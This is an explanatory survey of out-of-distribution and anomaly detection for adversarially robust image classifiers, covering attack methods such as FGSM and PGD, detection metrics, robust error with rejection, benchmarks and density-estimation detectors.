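# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detection in adversarial robustness, and the limits of density-estimation detectors

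## Adversarial perturbations, unfamiliar inputs and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data. Anomaly detection is broader and identifies inputs that differ markedly from normal data, whatever the cause. Both are relevant to adversarial robustness, the study of how models behave when someone deliberately alters an input to make them fail. A system can withstand such an attack if the model still gives the right answer, or if a detector flags the input as abnormal and the system gives no answer.

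A defender usually has plenty of normal data and no list of future attacks, so a natural approach is to fit a detector to the normal data alone and flag whatever does not match. Three claims about such a detector are often confused: that it needs no attack data, that it catches new attacks, and that it withstands attackers who know about it. The first is true by construction, but it does not show that the detector works, since a detector that never raises an alarm also needs no attack data.

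### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes a probability for every label and returns the label with the largest, which is called its confidence. Three image collections come up constantly: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes). An ordinary classifier has no label for "none of these", so a network trained on CIFAR-10 will still return one of its ten classes when given a picture of a shoe, sometimes with high confidence.

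In 2013 a second weakness came to light. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made a network misclassify images by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also fool a different network trained on different data. The usual definition, as Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, write it, is that x′ is an adversarial example for the input x and classifier f if

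x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The bars denote a norm, which measures the size of δ. The maximum norm (L∞) limits the change to each pixel value, while the Euclidean norm (L2) limits the overall length of the change. Images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight levels.

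*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why such small perturbations can fool a classifier. It applies even to a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε·m·n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the total shifts by about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the weights are equally large, randomly adding or subtracting ε from each value typically shifts the total by less than twice the average weight size.

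Progress in making classifiers resistant to attack has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the 186 adversarially trained models (models trained on attacked images) on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation limit of 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images but only 75.28% of attacked ones, and these are tiny images with only ten possible labels. Detection might close some of that gap, provided the scoring gives credit for refusing an input.

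### Four ways to build an attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It uses the loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would do more harm, and the attack moves each value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

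x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where y is the true label. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. The confidence figure matters for detection. If attacked inputs reliably left the classifier unsure, its own confidence would serve as the alarm and nobody would need anything cleverer.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. It usually starts from a random point within the budget, and after each step it pulls the image back inside the allowed region, an operation written Π:

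xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues measured the effect of the extra steps in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist attack, scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD, with both attacks limited to a budget of eight levels. Networks trained on FGSM examples with large budgets had no robustness against PGD, an early case of a defence fitted to one attack failing against a similar one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

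DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips an image's label, rather than fixing a budget and doing the most harm within it. For a linear two-class classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest change is exactly r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖², which moves the image perpendicularly onto the boundary. A neural network has a curved boundary, so DeepFool treats it as flat near the current image, steps to the nearest flat piece, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) used it to change an image's label from "whale" to "turtle". On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, their perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's own Euclidean length, against 4.7% for FGSM at the lowest strength that fooled the network on 90% of images. DeepFool is greedy and may not find the true minimum, but it is still a much harder test for a detector than FGSM.

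In a patch attack, the attacker replaces a small part of the scene with a printed pattern, which can be as garish as they like. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues optimised a patch over many training images, pasting it in at random positions, sizes and angles and adjusting it each time to raise the probability of a chosen label. The resulting patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen. One network labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence, but the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence, when the patch was placed on the table as a sticker. A limit on the change to each pixel hardly describes such an attack, because the attacker changes only a small area but can change the pixels in it by any amount.

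### Other reasons for an input to look strange

A photograph of a cat with a PGD perturbation shows a familiar object, but the image has been deliberately altered. A bicycle is a new object to a classifier with no bicycle class, so any label the classifier assigns will be wrong. A cat in fog is a familiar object in bad conditions, and ideally the classifier would still label it correctly. A hairless cat is rare but belongs to the distribution, in a low-density part of it, so refusing to classify it is a mistake.

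Semantic shift is the arrival of new classes, while covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the meaning of the labels the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an unknown bicycle as an example of the first and a system that has to work at night as an example of the second. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), classes adversarial examples as covariate shift, along with changes of style and domain. It notes that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether models generalise, and semantic shift to test detectors. A good result on a standard OOD benchmark therefore mostly shows how well a detector recognises new classes, and may not show anything about how it handles attacks.

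*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counts CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, as in-distribution, so a detector that flags those images has made an error. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, applies the same principle in its full-spectrum setting, where the ideal system flags only new classes and tolerates changes that preserve an image's meaning. But a faint adversarial perturbation also preserves the meaning, and a detector sensitive enough to pick it up will probably react to fog and blur as well. Whether that counts for or against the detector depends on the benchmark. The proper response also depends on the type of shift, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists cleaning the input, discarding it and retraining the model as remedies for different shifts.

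### Is an adversarial example out-of-distribution?

Whether an adversarial example is out-of-distribution depends on whether it is judged by its meaning or its pixels. An image of a panda with invisible noise added still shows a panda, so its meaning is not out-of-distribution, but its pixels have commonly been considered so. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids, and researchers picture that part as a thin curved surface called the data manifold. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), an early detection paper, explicitly assumes that adversarial examples lie off this surface.

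In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, so that they knew the manifold exactly. Then they attacked a classifier with PGD and looked for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, which means the perturbations had left the manifold nearly at right angles. This should make them easier to detect, although the distance from the manifold is only about the size of the perturbation.

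Stutz and colleagues then made adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. They altered the hidden settings that generate a letter, such as its rotation, instead of changing its pixels directly. The results are legitimate letters that the classifier misreads, and Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalisation errors. Even a detector with perfect knowledge of the data distribution would have no basis for flagging them. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had found such cases in an artificial problem with data lying on spheres. It is less clear how common they are in practice. Stutz and colleagues found them significantly harder to produce than regular adversarial examples, whereas *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for on-manifold attacks. Researchers have to approximate the manifold for real photographs,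 and differences in the approximation may explain some of the disagreement.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally on the way to its answer. A perturbation that barely shows in the pixels must still change the activations in order to change the label. The changed activations may look unlike those of any normal input, or just like those of a normal input from the wrong class.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) shows that detectors using different parts of the same network can give opposite results. The paper reverses the usual attack by making large, visible changes to an image while keeping the classifier's answer correct. Some images ended up as coloured noise. Detectors based on the network's outputs, using either its confidence or an energy score computed from them, flagged 0% of the altered images. A detector based on the network's internal features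 flagged 100%, using Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from a mean scaled by the spread of the normal data. An attack adapted to evade that detector got past it and remained just as successful against the classifier.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most detectors compute a score for each input and treat the input as abnormal if its score passes a chosen threshold. Here, a higher score means more abnormal, though many papers use the opposite convention. The threshold can be set without any attacks, for example by choosing the value that only 5% of a set of normal inputs exceed. Borji did this with clean images kept apart from those used to fit the detector, because reusing the fitting data understates the rate of false alarms. A perturbation is unseen only if it played no part in fitting the detector, tuning its settings or setting its threshold. Karunanayake and colleagues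 point out that some methods for detecting both OOD and adversarial inputs use different parameters, including thresholds, for each.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a random abnormal input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. If three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two attacks score 3 and 5, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that assigns scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

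FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning varies between papers because they define "positive" differently. *OpenOOD* (2022), Yang and colleagues, and *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) treat normal inputs as positive, so the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, and FPR95 is the share of abnormal inputs it also accepts. If anomalies are positive, the detector catches 95% of anomalies, and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs mistaken for normal ones, but then describes it as a guide to false alarms, which in everyday language would be normal inputs flagged as OOD.

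The two figures can differ widely. For example, a detector might score 90% of attacks higher than any normal input, while the scores of the other 10% have the same distribution as those of normal inputs.

| Measure | Normal inputs as positive | Anomalies as positive |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold secures | 95% of normal inputs accepted | 95% of attacks caught |
| FPR95 | 9.5% of attacks missed | 50% of normal inputs flagged |
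| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |

This detector has to flag half of all normal inputs to catch half of the hidden attacks. Readers can compare FPR95 figures from two papers only after checking which class each paper treats as positive. AUROC doesn't depend on that choice, as long as the direction of the score is reversed when the labels are swapped.

Neither measure reflects how rare attacks are. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. It raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. To raise no more false alarms than true ones while still catching 95% of the attacks, the detector would have to flag no more than about one normal input in 10,500.

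## How robustness evaluations count a detector that can reject inputs

AUROC and FPR95 describe a detector on its own. A robustness evaluation must measure what happens when an attacker picks the worst input available, and researchers use "robust detection" for two versions of this test. In the first, the attacker alters a familiar image to fool the classifier, and rejecting the image counts as a success for the defender. In the second, the attacker tries to fool the detector itself by making a familiar image look foreign or a foreign one look familiar.

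### Attacks on the classifier and attacks on the detector

Karunanayake and colleagues call these "unified robustness" and "robust OOD detection". Let f be the classifier and g the detector, where g(x) = 1 means that the detector accepts x as familiar and g(x) = 0 means that it flags x. A system has unified robustness if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and g(x) = 1 for in-distribution x, 0 for any other x.

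Only the classifier faces perturbations here. Robust OOD detection puts them in front of the detector instead:

g(x + δ) = 1 for in-distribution x, 0 for any other x, for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The formula for unified robustness, read literally, requires the classifier to keep its original answer on an attacked image, so rejecting the image does not count as success. Karunanayake and colleagues also give a broader definition in prose, which includes methods that detect adversarial and OOD inputs with the same approach. A detector of adversarial examples qualifies only under this broader definition.

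Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, illustrate attacks on the detector with a system that recognises traffic signs. If a perturbed mailbox gets past the detector, the classifier may call it a stop sign and trigger the wrong action. If the detector flags a perturbed stop sign, the system fails to act on a real one. Their error measure gives the two failures equal weight:

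error = ½ · E_familiar[max_δ 1{g(x + δ) = 0}] + ½ · E_foreign[max_δ 1{g(x + δ) = 1}].

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, E is the average over images, and the maximum means that one harmful perturbation is enough. Several standard detectors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, failed badly even when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most one level out of 255.

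The two evaluations can score the same rejection in opposite ways. Suppose an attacker adds PGD noise to an image of a stop sign and the detector flags it. An evaluation of attacks on the classifier counts this as a blocked attack, while an evaluation of attacks on the detector counts it as a wrongly rejected stop sign. Better engineering can't remove this conflict, because a detector with perfect robust OOD detection at budget ε accepts every in-distribution image that has changed by up to ε. That includes all the images that fool the classifier, so the detector gives no protection against them. Chen and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that adversarial examples with small perturbations should count as in-distribution.

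### Robust error with rejection

For attacks on the classifier, Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a definition that does credit refusals. Treat classifier and detector as a single system f that returns either a label or the symbol ⊥, meaning "rejected". For an image x with true label y, the robust error with rejection is

R(f) = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ].

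An attacked image x′ counts as an error only if the system accepts and mislabels it. A clean image counts as an error if the system mislabels or rejects it, so a system that rejects everything fails on every clean image. Researchers can't check every possible x′, so they run the strongest attacks they have and report the resulting error, which may be lower than the true error.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 test images and three systems. Clean coverage is the share of clean images that a system accepts.

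| Out of 1,000 images | Moderate | Cautious | Hypersensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, accepted and correct | 920 | 595 | 920 |
| Clean, accepted but wrong | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Clean, rejected | 50 | 400 | 50 |
| Clean coverage | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| Attacked, rejected | 600 | 970 | 960 |
| Attacked, accepted and correct | 250 | 10 | 0 |
| Attacked, accepted but wrong | 150 | 20 | 40 |
| Robust error with rejection | 20% | 42% | 9% |

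The last row adds the accepted errors to the rejected clean images, assuming no image is in both groups. The accepted errors already include mistakes on clean images, since an attacker can leave an image unchanged.

A paper that reported only accepted errors would rank the cautious system (2%) far ahead of the moderate one (15%), even though the cautious system rejects 40% of ordinary images. Tramèr's definition reverses that ranking. The error rate also depends on the denominator. The cautious system's 2% is a share of all attacked images, but it accepts only 30 of them and gets 20 wrong, so its error rate on the attacked images it accepts is 67%.

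The hypersensitive system is a harder case, because it has normal clean coverage and the lowest robust error of the three, but it labels no attacked images correctly. Perhaps it rejects any image with even slight noise, including many that its classifier would have labeled correctly. Tramèr's definition doesn't count those rejections as errors.

Tramèr also proved a limit on how much rejection can achieve. One can turn any system that rejects inputs into an ordinary classifier, with no reject option, whose robust error at budget ε/2 is no higher than the original system's robust error with rejection at budget ε. When the original system rejects an attacked image, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of that image for one the system accepts, and copies its label. This always works for a clean image that the original system handles robustly. The search area contains the clean image, which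 the system accepts, and everything in the area is within ε of the clean image, where the system never accepts an input and gives it the wrong label.

Such a search is far too slow for a neural network, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr points to evidence that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does. So a claim of 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 with rejection should surprise readers as much as a claim of 90% at 4/255 without it. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without external data reached about 79% at 4/255.

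### Charging for rejections

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, tackle the problem of the hypersensitive system. (Jiefeng Chen is the first author of both this paper and the 2020 one on attacks against detectors.) If a self-driving system rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, a human may have to step in, so the rejection has a cost. They make that cost depend on r, the size of the perturbation, and never let it rise as r grows. Rejecting a barely altered image is expensive because the classifier should have managed it, while rejecting a heavily altered one may be the best anyone can do. They use two price schedules:

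step: cost = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, otherwise 0;

ramp: cost = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ.

With t = 2, rejecting an image perturbed by half the budget incurs a quarter of the loss of mislabelling it. For each image, the attacker picks the outcome with the higher loss, either a wrong label, which has a loss of 1, or a rejection, whose loss is set by the schedule. The total robust loss is the average of these losses over all images.

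Their main example is CCAT, an earlier method that trains a network to have calibrated confidence under attack and rejects inputs when confidence is low. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and reached 75.50% robust accuracy with rejection. But for 99.30% of the test digits, it rejected some perturbation no larger than 0.02, or about five levels out of 255. Its loss was 0.245 when rejections carried no penalty, and rose to 0.994 when rejections within the first 5% of the budget were penalized as much as mistakes.

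Any particular penalty for rejection is open to dispute, so Chen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve. For each α between 0 and 1, they count rejections as errors for perturbations up to size αε and don't penalize them for larger ones. At α = 0 the curve gives Tramèr's measure, and at α = 1 it gives ordinary robust error, with no credit for rejection. Readers can use the curve to calculate the total loss for a penalty that declines smoothly as perturbations grow. The curve would show CCAT's good score at α = 0 and its collapse at α = 0.05.

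Their own system rejects images close to the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose every clean image lies at least ¾ε from the boundary, and the system rejects anything within ¼ε of it. A perturbation of up to ½ε can't move an image into the rejection zone, so the system still labels it correctly. A perturbation of the full ε may move it across the boundary, but no more than ¼ε past it, so the system rejects it. A plain classifier would mislabel any image that crosses the boundary.

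The system did less well on real images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its best version had a total loss of 0.429, against 0.500 for the best alternative, so the attacker still succeeds on more than four images in ten. Penalizing rejections within the first tenth of the budget left that loss unchanged. At 16/255 the loss was 0.781, against 0.849. Chen and colleagues call these larger perturbations "unseen attacks" because training covered only the smaller budget. They are the same kind of perturbation at twice the size, so the result is little evidence of how the system would handle a patch or a rotation. On MNIST, the system did worse than some alternatives under the ramp penalty with t = 2, because it tends to reject large perturbations that other systems could classify.

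### How abstention entered the research agenda

The idea of giving a model credit for abstaining predates these formulas. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a model had to answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would have the model's code and weights and could submit any image, with no perturbation budget, as long as every human judge agreed that it clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. A single confident mistake would break the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize pool.

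To stop models from abstaining on everything, the contest rules required 80% accuracy on a private set of clean images. Abstaining on adversarial images carried no penalty, so the contest had the same gap as Tramèr's definition. A penalty that depends on perturbation size would not close the gap here, because an image that an attacker has found or staged has no original from which to measure a perturbation. The contest was stricter than robust error, which is an average. A system with 1% robust error looks excellent, but it would lose the contest to the first attacker who found one of its mistakes.

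Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up round with three fixed attacks, and they expected "uninteresting defenses" that would withstand those three but fail against others. To address this, they let attackers keep inventing new attacks. A detector that does well against a fixed list of attacks may likewise fail against others, even if its designers never trained it on the list.

Three years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, put detection in two places on their research agenda. Under robustness, they suggested detecting adversarial anomalies or assigning them low confidence. They also urged work on attacks whose form the defender does not know beforehand and on visible attacks, since malware only has to evade the detector and need not resemble a harmless file. Under monitoring, they described anomaly detectors as a way to warn operators of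 hazards and to catch misuse of AI systems by malicious users, who have a reason to try new methods because familiar ones are easier to block.

Detectors with different jobs need different tests. A detector that guards a classifier should be evaluated by its robust error with rejection. One that alerts human operators should be evaluated by its false alarm rate, because too many false alarms make operators stop paying attention, a problem that Hendrycks and colleagues call alarm fatigue. Hendrycks and colleagues also noted that anomaly detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise they had not seen before.

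### What the main benchmarks include

The two best-known public leaderboards cover different parts of the subject, and neither covers the detection of attacks. OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) has six boards, none of them for adversarial examples: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset), ImageNet-1K, and full-spectrum versions of the two ImageNet boards. On the CIFAR-10 board, which is typical, the "near" outliers are photographs of objects from other collections, and the "far" outliers are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

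*OpenOOD v1.5* treats OOD inputs as positive, the reverse of the first version, so the FPR95 figures in the two papers are not comparable. It also supplies a small set of outliers for tuning detector settings, with classes that do not appear among the test outliers. This is a clear improvement on earlier papers that tuned on the test outliers. But a detector tuned this way has still used abnormal examples, even if its designers fitted it only to normal data.

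*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks models by robust accuracy under L∞ and L2 perturbations, and separately by accuracy on common corruptions such as blur, but it does not evaluate rejection. An eligible model must return a score for every class, with no option to reject an input. The benchmark also excludes models that behave randomly, have zero gradients, or run an optimisation loop on each input, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. The last rule would exclude the boundary-based system of Chen and colleagues (2023), which runs a PGD attack on each image to decide whether to reject it. Croce and colleagues also examined how robust training affects OOD detection, but only as a side analysis, not as a ranking.

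*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects to this arrangement. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the rankings, changes images so strongly at 8/255 that even simple detectors catch almost all of them. The paper therefore argues that the leaderboard exaggerates the danger to any system with a detector. The objection has some merit when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. But AutoAttack is designed only to make the classifier fail, not to avoid detection, so these results are little evidence that the detectors would catch an attacker who tries to evade them.

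Official guidance is more general. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy and terminology of attacks and mitigations for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev and colleagues intend it as a common language that can inform later standards and practice guides. This would help because "robust detection" has two meanings in the field, but the taxonomy does not provide a rule for scoring detectors.

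### A four-level roadmap

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, argue that the omission of adversarial examples gives OOD benchmarks a false air of covering the open world. A post-hoc detector is one that engineers add to a trained classifier without retraining it. Lorenz and colleagues added four attacks to OpenOOD's software, found the performance of all sixteen post-hoc detectors they tried inadequate, and proposed four levels of evaluation:

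1. Test the detector on strong attacks, with settings that do not weaken them. FGSM is too weak because it takes only one step.
2. Go beyond the usual small network trained on CIFAR-10, preferably to ImageNet-1K.
3. Develop a countermeasure to the attack, bearing in mind that attackers have often broken new defences quickly.
4. Face adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the detector, or foreign images that an attacker has altered to look familiar.

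Lorenz and colleagues want every new OOD detector to be tested on at least the first level, whatever its main purpose. They include the fourth level for completeness, not as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. That is reasonable for a detector of new classes, but a detector used as a security measure has to reach the fourth level because its attackers will use attacks of that kind. Good results at levels one and two show that a detector catches certain attacks that don't take it into account. Level four also combines both threat models, so passing it could mean that a detector stopped attacks on the classifier or that it recognised a disguised out-of-distribution input, such as a mailbox.

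The roadmap does not specify how much to penalize rejections either. Lorenz and colleagues report AUROC and FPR95, which measure how well a detector separates attacked images from clean ones, regardless of whether the attack worked. In their setup, PGD fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 99.88% of attempts and FGSM on only 59.21%. If a test includes the failed attempts, flagging them improves the detector's score even though the classifier could have labelled those images correctly. Flagging them would not reduce a robust error with rejection.

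### Searching for outliers that a detector accepts

In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) search for plausible outliers instead of adding pixel noise, which is a narrow way to disguise an outlier. Their protocol, EvG (Evaluation-via-Generation), starts with a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. They use three generators. The first rotates, shifts, scales and shears a real outlier, and the second changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The third is StyleGAN2, a generative model that they train on a set of outliers to produce new images of the same sort from 64 numbers.

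EvG searches for the z that minimises s(G(z)), where s is the detector's anomaly score. An ordinary downhill search can get stuck at a poor solution, so Yoon and colleagues sample z with probability proportional to exp(−s(G(z))/T), where the temperature T controls how often the search moves uphill. At each step they make a small random change to z. They keep any change that lowers the score and sometimes keep one that raises it, with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows. After 2,000 steps they take the lowest-scoring image visited. The search needs only the detector's scores.

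The normal data were CIFAR-10 images, and the outliers were house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces. Eleven of the detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.935 on ordinary house numbers, and six of those were above 0.99, so they looked interchangeable. The table gives the AUROC of five of them on house numbers, first unmodified and then after a search for the worst version. A separate attack added pixel noise with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255.

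| Detector | Ordinary | Pixel noise | Rotation, scale etc. | Colour | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| Outlier exposure (trained on example outliers) | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| GOOD (trained for guaranteed resistance to pixel noise) | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.515 |
| ATOM (trained on hard and attacked outliers) | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
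| CSI (compares features learned without labels) | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

No detector did well on every test. ATOM was barely affected by pixel noise but did badly on generated house numbers. GOOD did worse on rotated and rescaled images than under the pixel noise it was trained to resist, even though moving a house number takes only a few parameters and a pixel attack can adjust 3,072 values. CSI did well under changes of position and colour, probably because its training included similar transformations, but its AUROC on generated faces was only 0.484. The Mahalanobis detector was especially weak on pink and cyan images, which it confidently accepted as normal.

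Yoon and colleagues also ranked the most normal-looking generated outlier against 10,000 normal test images. For the Mahalanobis detector on house numbers, only two of the 10,000 ranked as more normal than the outlier, so no usable threshold would have caught it. CSI did best, with 6,866 images ranked as more normal, but it would still have had to flag about 31% of normal images to catch the outlier.

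EvG tests only one direction of attack, in which out-of-distribution images pass as in-distribution, and it assumes that every image the generator produces is out-of-distribution. This assumption is safe when the outliers are house numbers and the in-distribution images are CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but it would be less safe if the outliers were, for example, a breed of dog missing from the training set.

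Images that fooled one detector tended to fool others built on similar principles, but outlier exposure and CSI each detected the images on which the other failed worst. Running both would have stopped those images, though a search against the pair might find others that fool both.

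## How density-estimation detectors turn an input into an alarm

A density-estimation detector fits a probability density to normal data and raises an alarm when a new input falls where that density is low. Its designers choose what to model, fit a density to normal examples, turn the density into a score for each new input, and set a threshold on the score. Attack data can enter at any of these four steps, and a good result means less if it does.

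### What the density describes

The most direct choice is to model the density of the pixels. This density does not depend on any particular classifier, so one detector can work with many. But it has to cover everything that varies between photographs, most of which is irrelevant to the label. Many designers therefore model a classifier's features, which are its activations, usually those of the last hidden layer. There are typically a few hundred or a few thousand features, and their values tend to be similar for images of the same class.

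A detector can also use several layers at once. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, found that scores from earlier layers often separated abnormal images from normal ones better than last-layer scores did, including for DeepFool perturbations. However, scores from different layers have different scales, and some layers are uninformative. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, described a general method that computes a statistic at each layer, converts the statistics to a common scale, merges them into one score, and compares that score with a threshold.

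### Kernel densities and nearest neighbours

The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* measures how closely the training images surround a new input in the space of last-layer features. If the network gives x the label t, the density estimate is

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over the training images xᵢ in Xₜ,

where φ(x) is the feature vector, Xₜ is the set of training images of class t and |Xₜ| is their number. (A constant factor, the same for every input, is left out.) The anomaly score is −log K(x). A training image with identical features adds 1 to the sum, one at distance σ adds 0.37 and one at distance 2σ adds only 0.02.

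The bandwidth σ controls how far each training image's influence reaches. If σ is too small, the density consists of isolated spikes, and the detector flags normal inputs that fall between them. If it is too large, the density spreads over regions that contain no normal data. One common rule, which requires no attacks, is to choose the σ that makes the training data most likely. The calculation leaves out each point's contribution to its own density, because otherwise the best σ would be zero.

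The sum includes only examples from the class the network chose. When an attack makes the network label a cat as a dog, the detector compares the image with real dogs, so features that would be ordinary for a cat can still set off the alarm. The paper followed a few MNIST digits through the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps and is nearly the same as PGD. As the steps accumulated, the density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the predicted label changed. The attack was therefore moving the digits towards the wrong class's normal data, and the detector works only if the attack stops before they reach it.

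Other detectors use the distances to the nearest neighbours without estimating a density. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the main rival in Lee and colleagues' experiments, takes the distances r₁ to rₖ from an input to its k nearest normal examples and computes

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹.

If the neighbours evenly fill a region with d dimensions, the result is close to d. The idea is that an attacked input has left the thin region of normal data, so its neighbours are spread over more directions and it gets a higher value.

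Raghuram and colleagues look at the neighbours' labels. At each layer they count how many of the k nearest neighbours belong to each class, and compare the counts kᵢ with the proportions πᵢ that are usual for inputs with the same predicted label:

T = Σ kᵢ · log( kᵢ / (k · πᵢ) ).

Suppose images labelled "dog" usually have nine dogs and one cat among their ten nearest neighbours. An image with exactly those neighbours gets T = 0, while one with five dogs and five cats gets T = 5.1. To put the layers on a common scale, Raghuram and colleagues convert each statistic into a p-value, the share of normal inputs with a value at least as extreme. They then merge the p-values using standard methods for combining statistical tests, so they don't need example attacks to decide how much weight to give each layer.

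### Gaussians and Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues model the features of each class as a Gaussian, the multidimensional bell curve. Every class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

μ_c = average of φ(xᵢ) over the training images of class c,

Σ = average of (φ(xᵢ) − μ_c)(φ(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images, with c the class of xᵢ,

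d²(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The score d² is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The log of the Gaussian density for that class is −½d² plus a constant, which is the same for every class because all classes share the covariance matrix Σ. Flagging inputs with a large distance is therefore the same as flagging inputs with a low density under the nearest class.

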